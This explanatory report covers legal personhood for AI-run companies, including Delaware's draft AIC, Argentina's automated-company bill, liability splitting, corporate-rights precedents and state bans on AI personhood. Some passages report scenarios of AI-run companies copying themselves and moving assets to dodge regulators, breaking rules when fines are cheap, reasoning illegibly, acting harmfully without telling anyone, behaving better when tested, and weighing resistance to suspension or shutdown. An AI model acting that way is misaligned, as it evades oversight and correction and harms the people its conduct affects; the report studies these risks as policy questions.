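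Milei and the historian Yuval Harari have exchanged views on legal personhood for AI agents, according to a caption in an opinion article by Beato (2026), *Para jugar el Mundial Tech, necesitamos reglas de juego*. Harari fears that AI rights would make a dangerous system harder to switch off. This concern has less force if only the company has rights, because shutting down its AI might break contracts and cost the owners money but would not violate any rights of the AI.

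Beato accepts that parts of the reform still need work. He argues that a modern legal framework, together with a stable economy, could make Argentina an important regional technology centre. This is a reason to modernise company law in general, and much of the reform could go ahead without automated companies. The Senate began debating the proposal in June, and it was still a bill in late September.

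### The three forms compared

In the table below, the Argentine column assumes that the final law requires a human representative and a promoter with unlimited liability, and otherwise applies ordinary company rules.

| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware AIC (draft) | Argentine automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | The company owns property, makes contracts and sues | The company has similar powers within its stated purpose, but cannot be a bank | The company owns property, makes contracts and sues |
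| **Who decides** | Human directors, whom the shareholders elect | An AI manager, which the member can retrain or replace; only the member can sue for the company | AI, with a human representative for dealing with officials and courts |
| **Who pays** | The company; shareholders normally lose only what they invested | The company; the member must keep it capitalised and is liable in cases such as fraud | The company, then the promoter without limit |
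| **Who can end it** | Its directors and shareholders; a court, if the attorney general proves abuse; the state, for unpaid tax | The member at will; a court for cause; the Secretary of State on reasonable grounds, without a judge | Its owners, or the state under general company law |

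## Whether fines and dissolution would restrain an AI-run company

Delaware's draft would let officials dissolve an AI-run company without going to a judge. But the threat of dissolution deters misconduct only if whoever makes the company's decisions would lose something if it were dissolved. In an ordinary company, the owners could lose money and the managers could go to prison. An AI manager cannot go to prison, so deterrence would depend more on fines and dissolution.

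### What owners and managers have to lose

Suppose a waste company could save $1 million by dumping chemicals in a river. It has a 10% chance of getting caught, and the fine is $5 million. The fine costs $500,000 on average, so the owners expect to gain $500,000 from dumping.

Dissolution would cost the owners more than a fine. If a waste company earns $2 million a year and would have operated for another ten years, dissolving it would cost its owners up to $20 million in future profit. A 10% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $2 million, which is enough to make dumping unprofitable on average. The loss would be smaller if the owners could invest their remaining money in a new waste company.

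The manager who has to order the dumping may refuse even if the owners would gain from it, because she would be the one to go to prison and most of the $1 million would go to them.

If an AI makes the decision, the owners can still lose money, and they can retrain or replace an AI that puts them at risk. An AI might be easier to deter in one respect than a human manager, who may take a risk to earn this year's bonus and leave before the company is fined. But owners can only prevent misconduct they can foresee or detect. Arbel and colleagues expect capable AIs to do harmful things at times without asking or telling anyone. They argue that such an AI will hold back if the penalty would set back its own goals. That only works if the AI's goals depend on the company's future. An AI whose only goal was to maximise this month's sales would have little reason to avoid a fine due next year.

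A legislature could make up for the missing threat of prison by raising fines. A fine of more than $10 million would make the dumping unprofitable, but only if the company could pay it.

### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived

States rarely revoke a large company's charter, even for serious wrongdoing. Prosecutors have worried more that a criminal conviction alone would destroy a company, and their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

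Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. The Justice Department investigated Andersen for destroying documents about Enron and, when plea talks broke down, charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). According to the Cato Institute, a jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it had closed in the United States by August. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005, too late to revive the firm, because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict on almost no proof of culpability.

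Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defence lawyers argued that the government should rarely charge a company with a crime, citing the thousands of innocent Andersen employees who had lost their jobs. Prosecutors increasingly chose deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company typically pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop the charge if it keeps its promises.

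Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked what had happened to other convicted companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports Markoff's finding that, of 51 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, 36 were still trading on the same stock exchange under the same name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on good terms. Only four had failed, none because of the conviction.

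The convicted companies in the study may have been unusually likely to survive, because prosecutors could have offered agreements to the fragile ones. The study also leaves out partnerships such as Andersen, but it is still good evidence that a large company can usually survive a conviction. Markoff wanted prosecutors to convict more often and save the agreements for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten. An auditor is the obvious example, because its clients pay for a signature that investors trust.

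An AI agent could also depend on its reputation. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a good record can, under certain conditions, discourage an agent from misconduct. An AI bookkeeper with five years of satisfied clients would have such a record to lose, but a company that an AI registered last week could start again under a new name for a filing fee.

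### One business split into 500 companies

Fines can deter a large company because it has assets to lose. Suppose a business has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and spending $200,000 a year on care would halve that chance. The business has $50 million in assets, which its owner can keep in one company or divide equally among 500. If one company holds everything and must pay for the full harm, care saves the owner an expected $250,000 a year, which is more than it costs. If the assets are divided, only the company that causes the harm is liable, so the owner can lose just $100,000 and has little financial reason to pay for care.

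| | One company with $50 million | 500 companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Most the victims can collect | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Expected damages per year without care | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected damages per year with care | $250,000 | $500 |
| Saving from care | $250,000 | $500 |
| Cost of care | $200,000 | $200,000 |

With one company, taking care costs the owner $200,000 and saves $250,000, so it is worth the money. With 500 companies, taking care saves the owner only $500, even though it would prevent just as much harm. The owner would save money by skipping it, and accident victims would collect 0.2% of what they were owed.

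Even splitting the company in two would remove the incentive to take care. Each half, with $25 million, would save $125,000 by taking care, which is less than care costs. Dissolution would not help much either, because an owner with 500 companies would lose only one.

People split businesses this way long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs carrying only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Running 500 companies is expensive when people run them, because each needs managers and bookkeepers. If software can do this work, the cost could fall to almost nothing.

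### Zucca's model of care

In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, Claudio Zucca treats legal personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets. Zucca asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care, which roughly means taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The paper finds that capital requirements for each company are ineffective when owners can split a business cheaply. Requiring somewhat larger companies would not solve the problem. If the owner in the example had to merge the 500 companies into 100, each with $500,000, taking care would save $2,500 instead of $500.

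Zucca's second result is that when companies running on the same model share a defect, the model's developer is in the best position to prevent the harm but bears only a small fraction of its cost under current liability rules.

Suppose 1,000 delivery companies use one model, and each has $10,000. Each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that makes every company's van crash, causing $50,000 of harm per van. The total harm would be $50 million, of which the companies could pay $10 million, leaving the victims with $40 million in losses. The developer could halve the risk by spending $220,000 a year on safety, which is worth doing because it would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year.

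If the developer had to cover 5% of the victims' $40 million, the safety work would save it only $10,000 a year. If it had to cover the full $40 million, the work would save it $200,000. The delivery companies would save the other $50,000 and might pay extra for a safer model, which would make the work worthwhile. But they would not pay for safety work they could not observe, and then the work would pay for itself only if the developer were liable for the whole $50 million.

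Zucca broadly agrees, concluding that the developer must bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay, or all of the harm if nobody can observe its safety work. The 5% figure comes from securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. Some rules make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca uses this figure to show how far existing practice is from what efficient care would require, but notes that the rule has a different purpose. The people an AI harms are also worse placed than investors because they cannot price the risk they bear.

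The third result is about rules that require a company to hold enough capital to survive with 99.5% probability, as some insurance regulation does. If a shared defect has a 0.4% chance of causing harm this year, a company could ignore it and still meet the standard, so halving that chance would not reduce the capital it had to hold. Such a rule is most likely to miss rare failures that affect every company at once.

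Zucca proposes three remedies:

- Courts should add together the liability of all companies under common control.
- Developers should be liable for harm caused by defects in their models, and should hold capital to pay for it.
- Regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

These results come from a model, not from a record of AI-run companies, and they depend on how much splitting costs. If each extra company cost $1,000 a year in fees and bank checks, running 500 companies would cost $500,000, more than the owner would save. But ten companies with $5 million each would cost only $10,000 to run, and would cut the owner's expected damages to $50,000 a year without any spending on care. Moderate fees would therefore reduce splitting without making care worthwhile.

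### Companies that copy themselves and move their assets

An owner could split a business before anything goes wrong. Hoel and Aguirre worry that companies run entirely by machines, which they call "M-corps", would split themselves up in response to an investigation.

In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. *Human Indignity* described a simpler version in 2018, in which one company creates another to break the law on its behalf and then cease to exist.

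M-corps would also have an advantage over honest competitors because they could break a rule whenever the expected profit was larger than the expected fine, while managers of a human-run company would have to consider prison as well. Prosecutors might struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because the evidence could be spread over millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

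*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a legal system working at human speed cannot enforce its rules against systems that act at machine speed. This is too pessimistic about some assets. Courts can freeze a bank account before its owner hears of the case, and they can often reverse a transfer that a debtor made to cheat creditors. A delivery company cannot move its vans to the Marshall Islands overnight. Moving assets out of a court's reach is much more plausible for a company that sells digital services, takes payment in digital currency and rents computers in several countries.

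Hoel and Aguirre propose several controls. Any company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction would have to name a person who really controlled it and would answer for its actions. A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. International standards against money laundering could keep M-corps out of the banking system.

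Markovic leaves open how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, and how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. The second problem may be harder to solve, because a company that expects to make millions from breaking the law could easily pay for the use of someone's name.

### What exactly the state would revoke

A driving licence belongs to one driver, so it is clear who has to stop driving when the state revokes it. An AI-run company has several parts that the state could try to stop:

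| What the state ends | What stops | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its business, once its affairs are wound up | The AI, perhaps in charge of a new company |
| One running copy of the AI | The work that copy was doing | Other copies with the same instructions and memory |
| The AI agent's registration | Its dealings with businesses that check the register | Its dealings with businesses that do not |
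| The model's weights | Every copy that depends on those weights | Copies that someone has saved elsewhere |

The right target for a penalty depends on what went wrong. Suppose Ruth's company uses a model that 10,000 other companies also use, and its AI cheats customers because she told it to increase sales by any means. Deleting the model's weights would disrupt 10,000 companies that had done nothing wrong. Stopping only her company's copy would achieve nothing, because Ruth could start another with the same instructions. Penalizing Ruth and her holding company would do more to deter her.

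If the model itself has a defect, dissolving Ruth's company would leave 10,000 other companies with the same problem. Regulators would need to stop all of them from using the model for the dangerous task until the developer fixed the defect. Aviation regulators did something similar in 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes.

Officials could stop an AI from operating without deleting it. Alexander and Simon favour suspending a dangerous AI while storing its weights and current state. For commercial regulation, the main advantage is that officials can correct a mistake. The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction too late to save the firm, but a suspended AI could resume work if a court later cleared it.

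An AI could also have less reason to resist suspension than dissolution. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Kaal argues that an agent may do better by accepting a temporary pause if it will keep its record and whatever it needs to resume. This holds only if the agent can postpone enough of what it wants and would lose its record if caught resisting. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens this incentive and may reverse it.

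### Capital, insurance and registration

Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital, as in Delaware's draft, would ensure that victims could collect something, but it would not prevent splitting. Adding together the liability of companies under common control would be more effective. In the example, the owner's $50 million would again be at risk, and taking care would save $250,000. Officials would have to know who controlled each company, so the rule would work best with a register of owners.

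Insurance could also restore the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls an injurer "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims fully, which leads it to take too little care. Such a company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the 500 companies would cost about $500,000 a year before the insurer's costs and profit, but would save them only $1,000 in expected damages.

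If the law required full cover, an insurer could offer a discount of up to $250,000 for taking care, which would give the owner a reason to spend the $200,000. The insurer would need a way to check that the owner had spent it. Defects shared by many companies would still be hard to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* considers whether leading AI developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, and suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that amount. Larger disasters would need another source of money.

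Registration would make it easier to find a company's owner or insurer, but it would not give the company any more money. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that businesses already check the identity of human contractors and customers, and argues that accepting unregistered AI agents holds them to a lower standard even though they can do more and act faster. Under its proposal, a business's software could automatically refuse to deal with an agent that could not prove it was registered, which would be much faster than waiting for a court order. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt their A-corp system voluntarily, so they also discuss legal mandates. Any voluntary register would probably have the same problem, because the companies with the most to hide would have little reason to join.

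### Making a human or a developer pay

Requiring a responsible human would bring back the threat of prison for deliberate crimes. Making that person liable for the company's debts would also defeat the tactic of splitting a business into many companies, because someone behind 500 companies would be liable for all of them. Argentina's bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). This safeguard is strong if the promoter is rich and really controls the business, but weak if the promoter has no savings and has agreed to sign the papers for $20,000.

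California has taken a more limited step. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet as opponents.

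The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and a victim who relies on negligence must still show that someone was careless. If Grace sued the developer of the AI that ran her down, for example, the developer could not blame the AI's independence, but it could argue that it had tested the model properly and that nobody could have predicted the accident.

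AB 316 helps with shared defects because it covers developers as well as the companies that use their models. But it does not make developers pay for every defect, as Zucca's remedy might, and it does not remove limited liability. If the only careless party is a company with $100,000, the victims of a $50 million accident will still collect no more than $100,000.

Of these measures, combining the liability of related companies and making developers pay for defects most directly address the reasons that taking care stops being profitable. Compulsory insurance would help when owners or developers have too little money. A responsible human is most useful against deliberate crime, where a large enough expected profit could outweigh any fine the company can pay.

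### What would settle the matter

Researchers could put AI agents in charge of simulated companies and vary the size of the fine, the chance of getting caught and the cost of forming a new company. The results would support Arbel and colleagues if misconduct fell as expected fines rose, and Hoel and Aguirre if the agents responded by moving assets to new companies. The agents would have to believe the consequences were real, since an AI that recognised a test might behave better than usual.

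A trial like Delaware's could provide evidence from real businesses if it recorded everyone who controlled each company. The most useful figure would be the share of damages that victims collected from AI-run companies, compared with the share collected from human-run companies of similar size in the same trade. Legislators would also need to know how many companies each owner had formed, and how many owners of dissolved companies had opened new ones.

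Insurers could test whether shared defects cause accidents at many companies by recording which model was involved in each claim. If accidents at companies using the same model were mostly independent, ordinary insurance could cover them. But a few years without a major shared failure would be very weak evidence that the risk is low, because a failure with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 95% chance of not happening in five years.

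## Whether limited rights stay limited

Delaware's draft would give AI-run companies a few powers for practical reasons and let officials revoke those powers. A 30-month trial could not show whether such limits last, but the history of American corporations offers some evidence. Corporations began with the powers in their charters and now have constitutional rights to free speech and equal treatment. Four Supreme Court decisions were central to this change.

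A new power lets a company do more, while an immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, makes the company harder for the state to control.

### Dartmouth College and the states' answer

A royal charter of 1769 put twelve trustees in charge of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and let them choose their own successors. In 1816 the state legislature tried to take over the college by raising the number of trustees to 21, letting the state's executive appoint the new ones, and creating a board of overseers with a veto. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

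In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled for the old trustees. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts, and Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract. Donors had given money because they trusted the college to follow its charter. They had since died, but Marshall called the corporation "the assignee of their rights" and said it stood in their place.

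Dartmouth College could already own land and hire teachers. It then gained a legal immunity that stopped the legislature from rewriting its charter without its consent.

Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a state could keep the power to change a charter by reserving that power when it granted the charter. Many states did so, including Massachusetts in a general law of 1831 and New York in its 1846 constitution. In 1872 Massachusetts used its power to repeal a Boston freight railway's charter and let a new company take over the tracks. A shareholder sued, but in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881) the Supreme Court upheld the repeal because the railway had accepted its charter on those terms. The state could end the company, though it could not confiscate its property.

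So the states largely denied later companies the immunity that Dartmouth had won. Delaware's power to repeal its corporation law comes from such a clause.

### Santa Clara and its headnote

California's 1879 constitution let most taxpayers, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. On land worth $1 million with a $400,000 mortgage, a farmer would pay tax on $600,000 and a railroad on the full $1 million. The Southern Pacific refused to pay. It argued that the rule violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws. Congress had proposed the amendment after the Civil War, largely to protect people freed from slavery.

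The railroad won *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) on a question of state tax law. State officials had included the value of fences in the railroad's tax assessment, though only the county could assess them. That value could not be separated from the total, so the whole assessment was void. The Court's opinion did not decide whether a corporation was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment.

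The case became famous because of its headnote, a summary that the court's reporter writes and that is not part of the decision. According to Quartz, the reporter, a former railroad executive, published a remark that Chief Justice Morrison Waite had made to the lawyers before they argued the case. Waite told them that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the amendment applied to these corporations, because they all thought it did.

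The headnote had no legal force, but the justices soon adopted the same view in their own opinions. In *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), Justice Stephen Field wrote that "person" included private corporations, which were "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose", though the mining company still lost. The main weakness of *Santa Clara* is that corporations gained an immunity against unequal treatment by the states without anyone having to explain why a corporation was a person, or which of a person's rights it should have.

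### Citizens United and Hobby Lobby

Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton when she was running for president in 2008. It wanted to pay to make the film free for cable viewers during the primaries. Federal law banned corporations from funding broadcasts that named a candidate in the 30 days before a primary.

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the federal ban on independent election spending by corporations. The majority reasoned in part that corporations are associations of citizens, that voters lose information when the government silences a speaker, and that the value of speech to the public does not depend on whether it comes from a person or a corporation. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the text of the First Amendment refers to speech, not speakers.

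The corporation in *Citizens United* already had the power to make films and spend money. The ruling gave it an immunity against Congress, which could no longer forbid this spending. The majority also denied that a state could make corporations give up free speech in return for advantages such as limited liability. States therefore could not respond as they had to *Dartmouth College*, by attaching a condition to new charters. Montana tried to keep its 1912 ban on corporate political spending, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 2012.

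*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) was about a Christian family's chain of craft shops, which had more than 13,000 employees. Federal rules required the company's health insurance to cover 20 kinds of contraception, and the family objected to four that it believed could end a pregnancy. Excluding those four could have cost the company about $475 million a year in penalties.

Hobby Lobby won by five votes to four under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 statute that protects a "person's" exercise of religion. The majority held that the word covered companies with only a few owners. The ruling exempted Hobby Lobby from one legal duty, and Congress could repeal that exemption because it rests on a statute.

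None of the four cases gave corporations a new power to act:

| Case | What corporations gained | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| *Dartmouth College* | Immunity against a state rewriting a charter | The states, for later charters, by reserving the power in advance |
| *Santa Clara* and later cases | Immunity against unequal treatment by states | The Supreme Court, or the country by amending the Constitution |
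| *Citizens United* | Immunity against bans on independent political spending | The Supreme Court, or the country by amending the Constitution |
| *Hobby Lobby* | Exemption from a duty that conflicts with the owners' religion | Congress |

Legislatures gave corporations their powers, but courts added most of the immunities. A legislature that grants narrow powers to AI-run companies therefore cannot be sure those powers will stay narrow.

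### Whether an AI-run company would inherit these rights

Hoel and Aguirre fear that legal standing granted to AI for practical reasons could expand, as it did for corporations. Lawmakers gave corporations standing because it was useful, and courts later added constitutional rights. An AI-run company might not need to win a case about AI, because its lawyers could point out that it is a company and that companies already have free speech rights. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, considers this perhaps the cleanest path to AI personhood in practice.

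The legal power to act could also help an AI claim protections for its own sake. Ehrett discusses lawsuits on behalf of two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. New York courts refused to treat the chimpanzees as legal persons, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Ehrett thinks AI fails the same test. But if the law let an AI make contracts and pay damages in its own name, the AI would already have legal duties, and a court would need another reason to deny it personhood. This risk is smaller under Delaware's draft, where the company owes the damages.

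The reply to Hoel and Aguirre is that courts gave corporations rights to protect people. Quartz reads *Citizens United* as protecting a right that belongs to the humans behind the company. On this view, an AI with no one behind it could not claim the same rights.

*Hobby Lobby* is the clearest support for this reply. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that when the law extends rights to corporations, "the purpose is to protect the rights of these people", meaning shareholders, officers and employees. He added that a corporation cannot do anything apart from the humans who own it, run it and work for it. That would not be true of a company run by software with no humans in it, so his reasoning gives such a company no claim to those rights. Field's description of corporations in *Pembina* would also exclude it.

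*Dartmouth College* fits the reply less well, because the people whose wishes Marshall protected were dead. If a college can represent its dead donors, a company might represent a founder who has left it, such as Kurki's property tycoon, who gives up his ownership. An AI company without members could therefore still represent someone in Marshall's sense.

The argument about associations of citizens in *Citizens United* supports the reply, but the argument about the value of speech does not, because a voter could learn something from an AI's advertisement even if no human had approved it. Character.AI's lawyers made a similar argument when they wrote that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Ehrett points out that Judge Conway was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech, but did not rule that it wasn't.

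In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI to remove hateful posts and let it decide what counts as hateful. She left the question open.

Even if courts fully accepted the reply, it would exclude only companies with no humans behind them, and Delaware's draft requires every AIC to have an owner. Suppose the AI that runs Ruth's company spends $100,000 on advertisements against a candidate who wants stricter AI laws, and Ruth never sees them. If the state fined the company, her lawyers would argue that she is a citizen who owns the company, so the fine punishes her speech. If they won, the AI would decide how to use Ruth's right.

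The opinions mostly support the reply about whose rights these are. Hoel and Aguirre could still be right about the practical result, because a state that cannot restrict the owner's company may also be unable to restrict the AI that runs it.

### A right that corporations never gained

Courts have also refused to give corporations some rights. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a company under antitrust investigation would not hand its papers to a grand jury. The Supreme Court held that a corporation, unlike a human being, may not refuse to give evidence against itself, because the state that created it must be able to check whether it has abused its powers. In the same decision, the Court gave corporations some protection against unreasonable searches.

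In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court again denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination, even though the man ordered to produce the records was his company's only shareholder. This limit has lasted 120 years, while corporations' other constitutional rights have grown. It would be useful against an AI-run company, which could not withhold its AI manager's records on the ground that they might incriminate the company.

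### Forrest on who counts as a person

Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York, argues in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) that American law has never had a single definition of a person. She describes how the law gave Black people, Indigenous people and women fewer rights than white men. New York, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island had all let married women own and control property by 1848, but it took another fifty years for every state to do so. Forrest concludes that people have adjusted both the definition and the rights that go with it to suit the times.

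Forrest sees the corporation as a possible precedent for AI because it shows that the law can grant rights to something that isn't sentient when people find that useful. But Forrest thinks the comparison "only goes so far". A company might shield an AI's makers from lawsuits without giving the AI any rights against them. If the AI is sentient, Forrest thinks it may deserve such rights, though not necessarily all the rights of a human. Unlimited free speech, for example, could let it spread misinformation on a huge scale.

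By "sentience", Forrest mostly means intelligence and self-awareness, so an AI could be sentient in Forrest's sense and still have no welfare interests.

Forrest slightly overstates how broad corporate rights are. Forrest writes that *Citizens United* lets corporations donate to a candidate's campaign, but the ruling covers independent spending and left the federal ban on such donations in place. The essay also lists *Hobby Lobby* among corporations' constitutional rights, although the company won under a statute.

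The essay gives good evidence that legal personhood can change, but not that it always expands. The history of married women is evidence that a limited legal status can last a very long time, even when it is unjust. Hoel and Aguirre worry that a limited status for AI would grow when it should not. If some AI systems turn out to have welfare interests, the greater danger may be that their status stays too limited.

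### States that bar AI personhood

Some legislatures have tried to settle the matter in advance. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that ban legal personhood for AI, declare that AI is not conscious, or include related rules. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also put the number of states that had passed them at four in September, when most state legislatures had finished for the year.

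Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to AI, along with "environmental elements", non-human animals and inanimate objects. It preserves the status of corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022 (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in 2023 with a similar list.

Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for eleven categories, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* explains that corporations keep their status under the law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, which also brought the chimpanzee cases, is challenging the law as a breach of the separation of powers.

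Tennessee's law is the newest. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, dates it to 28 April 2026 and records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The original bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but a Senate amendment removed those definitions, according to LegiList's *SB 837*.

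None of the four laws mentions sentience, and none stops an AI from running a company. This is surprising in Tennessee, where the sponsors cited AI chief executives as a reason for the bill (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). The law would stop a court from treating an AI chief executive as a person, but a company could still have one unless other company law prevents it.

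Ohio's House Bill 469 goes much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. Ehrett sets out its other main rules:

- An AI could not be an officer, director or manager of a company.
- An AI could not own or control property, including intellectual property.
- The owner or user of an AI would be responsible for harm it caused, unless product liability law put the responsibility on its developer or manufacturer.
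- A parent company would not be liable for harm from a subsidiary's AI without evidence of intentional wrongdoing.

The ban on AI managers would prevent anyone from forming something like Delaware's AIC in Ohio. It might not keep out one formed in Delaware, because courts normally let the state that chartered a company decide who may manage it. The ban on controlling property could also cover ordinary software such as Ruth's purchasing program, which arguably controls property because it spends her company's money while she sleeps. Ehrett supports the bill's aims but warns that its definition of AI seems to cover almost all computing, even calculators.

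The rule on parent companies would weaken the accountability the bill is meant to secure. If Ruth's holding company carelessly left its subsidiary with too little money and the subsidiary's AI injured Grace, Grace could not collect from the holding company without showing that it had done wrong on purpose.

The bill had not passed by early November 2026. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state's lawmakers were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline. Bills still pending at the end of the two-year session lapse, so the sponsors of this bill would have to reintroduce it.

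Similar bills have had mixed results elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Missouri senators held a hearing in March on a bill that would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from managing companies (Didonna, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, 2026).

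| | Status | Denies AI personhood | Mentions sentience | Bars AI from managing a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Idaho** | Law since 2022 | Yes | No | No |
| **North Dakota** | Law since 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| **Utah** | Law since 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| **Tennessee** | Law since 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| **Ohio (HB 469)** | Not passed by early November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no duty to consider new science. "Permanently" is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But legislators rarely reconsider a law unless they have to, so the proposed remedies are sensible. These include a ten-year expiry date and a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

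A declaration that AI is not sentient has little practical effect. A legislature can stop companies from blaming their software by making the companies liable, as California did, without deciding whether software is sentient. Ehrett adds that such a declaration may even suggest the opposite of what its drafters intend, because legislatures don't pass laws to clarify that ordinary tools, such as hammers, are not persons.

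The four enacted laws also do little to prevent the expansion of limited rights that Hoel and Aguirre describe. If a federal court held that an AI-run company had a constitutional right to spend money on elections, an Idaho statute could not override that ruling.

### What would show that a limited status can hold

The corporate record suggests that a limit is more likely to last if the legislature reserves the power to impose it from the start, as the states did after *Dartmouth College*, or if the state needs the limit to supervise the company, as in *Hale*. Neither condition guarantees that the limit will last, because a legislature cannot reserve a power to violate the Constitution.

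Delaware's draft could provide an early test. It allows no judicial review when officials remove a company from the trial program. A company that lost its business this way might argue that the state had violated the Fourteenth Amendment by taking its property without due process. If a court agreed, AI-run companies would have gained an immunity that the drafters meant to withhold. If the court upheld the rule, that would be some evidence that the limit could hold. But a judge might be less tolerant of the same rule in a permanent law, because companies would not have volunteered for a short experiment.

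A case about political spending would be more informative. A state could ban AI-run companies from buying election advertisements that no human had approved. If courts upheld the ban because no citizen had chosen to speak, they would be separating the AI's decisions from the owner's rights. If they struck it down because voters might want to hear the advertisements, Hoel and Aguirre's fear would seem justified.

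States could also try withholding a power instead of banning its use. Campaigners in Montana proposed in 2025 that the state stop giving corporations the power to spend money on politics. They argue that a corporation has only the powers its state grants, so it has no right to use one it never received. A court might still treat this as a ban. If the theory succeeded for ordinary corporations, a legislature could use it to grant AI-run companies commercial powers but no political ones from the start.

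Delaware's act would expire unless lawmakers extended it, and by then the participants might be profitable and paying lobbyists. If the trial went badly and lawmakers let the act expire despite the lobbying, they would show that they could take the legal status back. A few years without new rights would be much weaker evidence that the rights will stay limited, since 67 years passed between *Dartmouth College* and *Santa Clara*, and another 124 before *Citizens United*.
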